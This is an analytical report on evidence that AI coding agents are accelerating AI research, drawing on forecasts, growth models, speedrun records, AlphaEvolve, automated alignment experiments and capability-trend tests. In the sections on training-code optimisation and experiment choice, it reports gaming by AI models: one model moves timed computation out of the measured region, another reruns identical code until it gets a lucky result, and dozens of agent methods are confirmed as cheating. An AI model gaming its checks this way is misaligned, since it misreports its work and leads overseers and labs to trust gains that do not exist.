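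The forecasters also said how their answers would change if AI passed certain tests. They already expected AI to beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, so success there would barely have changed their answers. Assuming AI did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The sample was tiny and METR calls the results only suggestive, but the forecasters evidently thought that fast work on short, well-defined tasks would not be enough to produce such an acceleration.

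The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes a similar distinction. In the first stage, agents take over coding until they become an "Automated Coder", able to replace a lab's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the best human researcher. A third stage follows once AI has made human researchers obsolete. The model treats coding and experiment compute as slight complements throughout (ρ of about −0.15), so better coding adds less and less as experiment compute runs short. In the model's fastest scenarios, most of the later acceleration comes from taste.

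By August 2026 the group had a simpler way to forecast the Automated Coder, which uses the coding speed-up directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put the current speed-up at 2, well below what Anthropic's code count suggests. He assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, putting the Automated Coder around May 2028. Even a 20-fold coding speed-up would not by itself double the pace of progress under Greenblatt's constants. If coding took half the week and agents helped with nothing else, it would give a researcher uplift of 4.5 and an overall speed-up of about 1.85.

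Forecasts of when AI will automate coding have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, came with a model that forecast a superhuman coder by early 2027 on median assumptions. The group's December 2025 model moved this to the end of 2031. After coding agents improved faster than the group expected, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group judged that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. AI's effect on research had fallen further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the initial effect.

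In December 2025 the group added five years to its forecast, about two of them because it expected less acceleration before full automation. In the older model, if AI permanently doubled research output, algorithms would also permanently improve twice as fast, an assumption its builders hadn't noticed. Another of the five years came from including experiment compute, which the older model had left out.

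### Why a one-off gain fades

Economists usually describe how ideas get harder to find with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it says

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = k × R / A^h

Here R is research effort, which combines labour and experiment compute, A is the current efficiency of algorithms, and k is a constant. The exponent h describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If h is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. If h is 1, a lab whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice as much effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

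Labs have needed fast-growing effort to keep up a steady pace of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that research effort at frontier labs has roughly tripled each year, based on growth in staff and chips. If efficiency also tripled each year, h is 1. If it grew sixfold each year, as newer estimates suggest, h is about 0.6.

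Suppose agents suddenly multiply a lab's research effort by 1.77 and then never improve again, while staff and chips keep growing as before. At first, algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast as they would have without agents. But the lab uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speedup shrinks.

| Time since agents arrived | Research speed-up |
|---|---|
| At once | 1.77 |
| Six months | 1.34 |
| One year | 1.17 |
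| Two years | 1.05 |
| Three years | 1.02 |

The lab's lead levels off at about six months and stays there. A lab that triples its effort every year would have reached 1.77 times its starting effort in about six months anyway, so the agents only bring progress forward by that much. These figures don't depend on h, provided research was on a steady path beforehand, because a higher h makes ideas run out faster but also means that efficiency was growing more slowly to begin with.

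This affects the main estimate because Greenblatt's formula gives an instantaneous speed-up and leaves out diminishing returns. Anthropic's agents came into use gradually. If their effect began in early 2025 and grew in line with the quarterly code counts, some of the gain would already have faded by the second quarter of 2026. The Jones model then gives a research speed-up of roughly 1.4 for that quarter instead of 1.77, and an overall speed-up of about 1.2 if algorithms account for half of progress.

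Agents can sustain a research speed-up if they keep improving. To hold the speed-up at 1.77, total effort would have to grow sevenfold a year instead of threefold. If staff and chips grow as usual and labour has a weight of 0.55, researcher uplift would have to rise almost fivefold a year. Anthropic's code count rose from 2.5 to 8 times its baseline in the half-year to the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's formula, this means uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8, or about 3.2-fold a year. If uplift kept growing at that rate, the research speed-up would settle at about 1.6. If a lab reports the same large uplift two years in a row, its algorithmic progress is probably slowing back towards normal.

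Progress can still be very fast without any runaway effect. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa combines the Jones model with a rising share of research tasks that AI can do. The work goes only as fast as people can do the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles labour and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. He assumes that AI could do 25–50% of tasks in January 2026. He gives labour a weight of 0.12 to 0.35, so doubling labour raises research output by only 9–27%.

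Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and research output typically grows 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. Much of this growth comes from compute, which Kwa assumes grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The labour weight strongly affects estimates of today's speed-up, but it has little effect on his forecast because labour and compute both grow quickly. The forecast date depends mainly on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much more capable models must become to automate each further share of the work. As Kwa acknowledges, most of these parameters are educated guesses.

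### When better AI could sustain the acceleration

So far, uplift has been an input to the estimate, but it depends on how capable the models are, which depends on the algorithms that the research produces. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop and ask when it would be strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stops growing. Having AI do all the research would not guarantee this, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

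Their condition multiplies the strength of each link in the loop:

return to research × effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in effort. They set it at 1 because they assume both triple each year. For the last term, they estimate that a model's ECI score rises 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 7 points when it triples. With a return of 1, the next tripling of efficiency needs three times as much research effort. If people and chips don't supply that extra effort, the 7-point improvement in the models has to. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously (17% in ordinary terms).

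To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when studies had found no clear benefit from AI, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over that interval, each point would have added about 9%. That is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

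The gap is probably wider than that, because the 9% covers only labour, and research also needs chips. With a labour weight of 0.55, a fourfold uplift gives about 5% per point, and Kwa's 2.83-fold uplift gives less than 4%. The most recent figures are slightly higher. If capability rose by 7 points between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's code counts imply about 4.6% per point. The loop seems to be getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues also think, but by this measure it is less than a third as strong as it needs to be.

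Their threshold is uncertain. Replacing the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress with the newer sixfold one would alone lower it to about 9%. But the sixfold estimate comes from data in which a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points, while their figure implies 15. Using 9 points as well brings the threshold back to about 16%. The two changes offset each other because the threshold depends on how many points algorithms add in a year and how much research effort grew to produce them. If algorithms now add 10 points a year and effort triples, the threshold is 11%. If effort instead grows fivefold a year, as Anthropic's spending on research compute recently did, the threshold is 16%. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort is growing faster than it used to.

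Any of the links can also weaken as progress continues. Agents might run short of experiments, data or chips to run on, or might still need human judgement. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI will probably improve some parts of training much more than others, producing "growth spurts" that later stall. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half the training compute and agents can improve only one, even cutting that one's compute to zero would only halve the total. Some improvements also have hard limits. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed can at most become twice as fast.

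A loop could also speed up without making models much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms, which a lab can often check automatically, from the broad skills that matter across the economy. Agents could become very good at optimising training code while a lack of data kept other abilities improving at their usual pace. A lab might then report a large research speed-up that barely showed in an index covering many kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

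Money provides a further feedback loop, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the core one, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. The money loop already operates inside AI companies as they grow, but it is slower than the software loop because labs have to order chips long in advance. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning that growth becomes infinite in a finite time, within six years.

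That result assumes full automation of software research, where the condition for acceleration is different. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this case, with research labour growing in proportion to the efficiency of AI software while compute for experiments stays fixed. Progress then accelerates, roughly, if the return to research is above 1, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the available labour and the next doubling takes less than twice the work. Ho and Whitfill found that existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, and these estimates rely on poor measures of effort and progress. The AI Futures Project asks whether improving research taste alone could sustain acceleration after full automation. In the median case of its December 2025 model, each doubling of AI's effect on research takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38%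 of simulations the doublings get faster.

Whitfill and Cunningham, who call their calibration a loose first draft, say the least certain link for today's labs is how much a more capable model adds to the rate of algorithmic progress. They do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A lab could measure the link by randomly assigning research teams either a newer model or the previous one and comparing how much work they complete. If the two models were one ECI point apart, a 15% difference would put the lab near the threshold.

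## What AI agents have contributed to training methods directly

The estimate of a 1.3x or 1.4x overall speed-up assumes that people supply the ideas and agents mostly write the code, so it is too low if agents can also improve training methods by themselves. Agents have already done this in several experiments and at least one production system. But nearly all of the gains came from engineering or from new combinations of published ideas, and labs have confirmed few of them in their own large training runs.

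### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight H100 chips and train the model until it predicts web text to a fixed standard. The contest began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Some of their ideas have spread to far larger models. For example, the third record introduced Muon, a new rule for adjusting the parameters, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

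In April 2026 METR used Claude Code to classify the records by where each idea came from and how deep it was.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | Switching to a faster library for attention, a core step in transformers |
| Adapted with significant changes | 3.0× | Fitting a connection pattern from another kind of network to a transformer |
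| Invented for the contest | 1.6× | Muon |

Shallow changes, such as upgrading a library or tuning a setting, and moderate changes, which take some expertise, together made training about 21 times as fast. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. Invention became more common once contestants had caught up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records used an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

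Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. Specialist teams built all four agents for this kind of research. Two made low-level chip code more efficient, one tuned how the work was split across chips, and one changed the training schedule. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none as invented. The agent that changed the schedule also noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

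Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since recent human records look similar. The public history also doesn't show how much people steered the agents, how much compute the agents used, or how many attempts failed.

METR's own agent runs, reported in July 2026, avoid some of these problems. Six of them started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Two prolific contestants gave estimates implying that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. METR found that people would start to achieve more than agents for the same money at a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model, counting the cost of experiments as well as the AI itself. At $2,500 per 1%, even the best agents were at least as cost-effective as people only for about the first 1.2% of improvement.

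GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR re-ran their final code. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the changes. Wasteful experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that fixing this would let the agents make much more progress.

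Agents can do better on code that fewer people have already tried to optimize. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve his small training program. In about two days it tried around 700 changes and found about 20 useful ones that he had not found by hand. Combined, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%.

The AI company Prime Intellect has compared newer models on a NanoGPT speedrun. Claude Fable and Opus 5 did best at equal budgets, whether measured in time, experiments or output. Counting experiments instead of hours barely changed the ranking, so the leading models weren't ahead just because they ran more experiments. Several models also found a way to test small changes with less compute. Results vary a lot with the random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, so these models compared two versions of the code on the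 same seed.

None of these results shows that the same changes would help a frontier model. Muon also worked on large models, but many tricks that help a model with 124 million parameters may not, and some of the most valuable ideas show their full benefit only at large scale.

### Faster training code

Anthropic runs the same optimisation test on every model it releases. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and must make the program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview also reports results for models released between those two, with 16.5-fold for Opus 4.5 and 34-fold for Opus 4.6. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a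 fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure does not mean it can train its models 52 times as fast. The size of the speed-up depends mostly on how slow the original program was, and a production training run has far less room for improvement. Faster code also isn't algorithmic progress in itself. It helps research only indirectly, by making experiments cheaper.

The test also doesn't involve choosing a goal, since Anthropic decides in advance what to optimise and how to measure it. The model gets a clear result after every attempt, but high scores still need checking. In some attempts, Mythos Preview moved the real computation outside the timed part of the program, so only a lookup was timed. Anthropic excluded those attempts.

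The best-documented case in production is AlphaEvolve, a Google system for improving algorithms. Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the system uses the most promising ones as starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

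AlphaEvolve made one piece of code 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1%, because the overall gain is limited by that code's share of the total (Amdahl's law). A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the code's running time, so the code must have taken only about 5% of Gemini's training time. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a 1% saving normally comes about every two days, so AlphaEvolve would need to find such savings often to change the pace of progress noticeably.

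AlphaEvolve's other gains at Google were also mostly in engineering. An improved method for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. The saving in staff time may matter more for research speed. Tuning this kind of low-level code now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, describes the system as a regular tool in chip design. The system also took two days instead of months to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That is a far bigger gain than Google reported for Gemini, probably because Klarna's code had more room for improvement.

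AlphaEvolve also found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969. But Google DeepMind does not credit that discovery with any saving in Gemini's training.

### Agents as alignment researchers

Alignment research at Anthropic has tested whether agents can develop training methods rather than just speed up code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, a small model judged which of two chat answers was better, and a model about eight times its size learned from those often mistaken judgements. A score of 0% means the larger model ended up no better than the small one, and 100% means it did as well as if it had learned from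 the correct answers.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and AI use. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results through a forum.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. They started with the researchers' code for the published methods, put in far more hours than two people could in a week, and could submit any number of answers for scoring. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered well under 97% of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers.

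The methods the agents found went beyond engineering, though they relied heavily on known techniques. One of the best, which recovered 93% of the gap, used signs inside the larger model of which answer it treated as correct. It gave more weight to examples where these signs agreed with the teacher, then adjusted the model to choose the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appeared. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful research directions to fail.

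The agents' best method also worked on two kinds of task they had not developed it for, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The larger test applied an agent-designed method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. It combined the teacher's judgements with the stronger model's own preferences between answers, but on production data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, whereas Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap. They tried only one simple way of measuring the preferences and suspect that a better one might have worked. The result doesn't rule out that agents'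 ideas can transfer, but the gain was disappointing given how well the method had done on small models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems and found that the resulting methods transferred better. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten failures such as deception, flattery and inventing facts. Each method had to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters in about 30 minutes on one chip, without copying answers from a stronger model. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

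Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours to write up an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. In separate runs, starting the agents from a researcher's idea made no difference to their performance.

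The agents mostly followed the literature. Of their methods for reducing flattery, 98% had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, building on an approach from 2023. Chen and colleagues got more original methods from the agents by rejecting ideas that another model judged too familiar. Originality scores then rose above those of the human ideas. In later behavioural tests, the more original method did much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing flattery.

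Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a near-frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This is the strongest evidence here that an agent's work can remain effective at production scale. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same ten failures that the audit measured, and it could change only the data, not the training method. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

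All of these experiments reduce failures that researchers can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such measure, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Improvements in capability are often easier to measure than improvements in safety, so agents may contribute more to capability research. However, labs haven't published a comparable experiment on their own capability training.

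### Choosing what to try

Agents' judgement is strongest when someone has already chosen the problem and the agents can check their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the choice of experiments from the coding. A model or a human expert decided what to try on each of eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried out all the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each problem, out of at least two (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

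Choosing experiments better has the same effect as having more compute to run them, so it could add to the main estimate. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, Opus 5.5's efficiency of 2.3 times the experts' would make research about 1.45 times as fast. That would be a large addition, but it may not carry over to frontier research because the test problems were small and gave quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The 0.54 may be too low, because the experts had been able to see their scores. If Opus 5.5's efficiency fell by the same proportion, it would be only about 1.1 times the experts', and research would speed up by about 5%.

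The models' efficiency in reaching good solutions has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has kept improving at its earlier pace.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final solutions by originality. It found that many combined published techniques in new ways and some modified them, but none contained a new component. The experts didn't produce one either, so a week with a single chip may be a poor setting for invention.

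The experts were better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. In a more blatant case reported by Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments at the end of an optimisation task, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky time, and recorded that time as a new best. Of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed among 1,601 methods, 26 involved the same trick. A lab that trusted such results would waste large trials on improvements that don't exist.

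Anthropic has also tested models' judgement on its researchers' real work. It found 129 moments between January and March 2026 when a researcher using Claude Code had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models each session up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each proposal with what the researcher did. It judged Opus 4.5's proposal better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

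Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had made a poor decision. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' ideas were better only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be poor for the model to beat them more than half the time overall. It could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers can tell when to use its suggestions.

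Models have done worse at choosing between whole projects. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final dataset has 92 pairs of proposals with a clear winner. Claude Fable 5 picked the winner 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for researchers, and nearly all the other models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. The correct answers are also only researchers' opinions, because nobody has carried out the projects.

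Other studies find similar weaknesses. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised only 5% of the machine-learning proposals that experts considered weak. A harsher prompt raised this to 56%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the good ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research up to 2025, with the papers that people published in 2026. The models could identify the topics researchers went on to study but rarely the specific approaches they took. In expert reviewers' ratings, the AI proposals trailed human papers most on their chance of success.

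These tests used different models and standards, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the results are consistent with OpenAI's experience that planning is among the tasks its agents do worst. An agent that chooses the next experiment well can still use a month of a lab's compute on the wrong project.

### Claims of major discoveries at Anthropic

In the first weeks after Anthropic gave its staff Mythos Preview, several claims circulated that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, reconstructing the full sequence of events made it less clear who deserved the credit.

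Anthropic also interviewed the people behind the advances that made Mythos Preview so capable. They said they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence on the question but has not published the details, because they would reveal its research.

Outside testers found signs of more independent ability when they gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. The model rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test those four. But the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback. The model missed the fifth insight partly because it judged its own ideas poorly and drew conclusions too confidently.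 It had little time, so the result is a lower bound on what it could do.

Anthropic's follow-up checked only claims that someone at the company had thought worth making. The most impressive claims were likely to look weaker once checked, and the follow-up would have missed any useful idea from the model that a researcher had adopted without crediting it. It also covered only the first weeks with a model that newer ones have since surpassed. An audit of a random sample of the changes that went into a newer model's training would avoid the first two problems, but no lab has published one.

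## Whether capabilities have improved faster since coding agents arrived

If agents speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index should now be rising by 18 to 20 points a year instead of the usual 14. The best models of late 2026 are ahead of the old trend. But progress also sped up in 2024, when agents could have helped very little. Larger models or more reinforcement learning would also raise scores.

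### Testing for a break in the trend

Besides the ECI, researchers use METR's time horizon to test for acceleration. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Time horizons grow exponentially, so researchers check whether their logarithm follows a straight line over time.

Analysts usually keep only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out. They fit a straight line to those models' scores, then fit a second line whose slope changes at some date, called the break. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a rise from 8 points a year to 15 is a ratio of about 1.9.

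A line with a break always fits past scores at least as well as a straight line, because it has more adjustable parameters. A fairer comparison is to fit both to the early data alone and check which better predicts later scores.

The date when the trend changed is easiest to get wrong. An analyst who tries a dozen dates and reports the one with the largest speedup will find acceleration in almost any noisy series, and short periods make this worse. If each score is typically off by 2 points, the difference between two scores is typically off by about 2.8 points. Over two months, that is an error of about 17 points a year, which is more than the whole trend.

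Anyone testing the effect of agents should therefore use something other than capability scores to choose the date. Most of the rise in Anthropic's code output came after late 2025, and a model takes months to develop, so agents probably had little effect on models released before 2026.

Even with the right date, a 1.3- or 1.4-fold speed-up is hard to detect. After a full year, the best model would be only about 5 points ahead of the old trend. Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder at the end of 2025, was about 7 points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. Finding no acceleration in the first months of 2026 would therefore be only weak evidence that agents had no effect.

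### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI finds that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Progress on METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The measured speedup depends heavily on which model the earlier trend line starts from. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 7.9 points a year between Google's GLaM in December 2021 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Starting from GPT-3.5, released only three months after GLaM, gives 4.2 points a year. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose by 16.6 points a year, which is 2.1 or 4.0 times the earlier rate. Epoch AI fits its lines to many models, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

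Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration by comparing how well eight curves predict later data: a straight line, a line with at most one break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upward, the steepest of which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data, predicted the next six months (a period it had chosen in advance), then added one more observation and repeated the process.

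| Measure | First forecast used data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | accelerated |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | accelerated |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | accelerated |
| Index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | straight line fits best |

Across the three measures that accelerated, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held when Epoch AI counted only the main releases from three large labs, and when it used the best score on each day so that frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the study doesn't establish a precise growth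 rate.

WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Labs have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of setting, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much.

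Coding agents can't explain why the pace of progress almost doubled in 2024. Anthropic's code output had not yet risen, and AI tools were still slowing developers down in METR's first trial a year later. Labs evidently sped up by other means, so another acceleration need not come from agents either. Any test of agents should use the faster trend since 2024 as its baseline, because comparing 2026 with 2022 and 2023 would count gains from reasoning models as gains from agents.

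### Slope ratios in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic began reporting slope ratios in April 2026, in its system card (a public report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview. It uses them mainly to rule out a large effect from AI, arguing that if its models aren't improving faster than before, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't speeding up their improvement. This inference could be wrong if agents are making up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as slower growth in training compute.

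Anthropic fitted its version of the index, the AECI, to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then tried a break in the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

The higher ratio depends on a single new model, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days after Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had waited another month, the same gain would have given a slope of about 45 points a year and a ratio of 2.9. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure the model well, and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score. To check the result, the company removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier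 release, in case every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears.

An error in the scale may have exaggerated the slopes, but not their ratio. Todd was told that Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the weaker June version. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, this would have made every slope about a quarter steeper, and dividing one slope by another cancels the error.

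Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. It also pointed out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so the slope measures the effect of those models. The effect of Mythos Preview on research could appear only in later releases.

The next release did not continue the steeper trend. Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. At the 13.6 points a year that Anthropic then gave for the earlier trend, Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. A one-time jump can produce a high slope ratio even if growth then continues at its old rate, so later models were needed to distinguish such a jump from a lasting increase in the growth rate.

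| Model | What the card or a report of it gives |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | slope ratio of 1.86 or 4.28 |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 1.0 point above the earlier trend |
| Opus 5 | AECI of 162.1, on the trend line set by Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AECI of 162.0, on the same line |
| Opus 5.5, September 2026 | speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | speed-up of about 1.7 |

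Opus 5 was the first Opus model to reach the higher line, according to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. It scored slightly above Fable 5's 161. Anthropic judged it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and still below the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic found no sign that progress was speeding up further with Mythos 5.1. The model's 95% interval ran from 158.2 to 169.0, which is about nine months of progress at the usual rate.

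AECI scores from different cards aren't directly comparable. Fable 5 scored about 161 when Opus 5 came out, but 169.9 in Kaplan's December figures. The model was the same, so the scale must have changed. A slope ratio is therefore meaningful only if all its scores come from the same version of the index.

The estimates in the last two rows come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which contrasts the first with Greenblatt's expectation of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from 1.7 to about 1.9. These figures don't contradict the Opus 5.5 card, in which Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. A speed-up of 1.5 or 1.7 is less than a doubling, and AI may have caused only part of it. If agents make progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, they account for about half of the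 extra speed in an estimate of 1.7.

In its evaluation for the Opus 5.5 card, METR (2026) separated two questions: whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Capability tests of a new model mainly help answer the first question. METR spent ten business days testing Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a small-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It did not try to determine whether Anthropic had met any threshold in its own policies.

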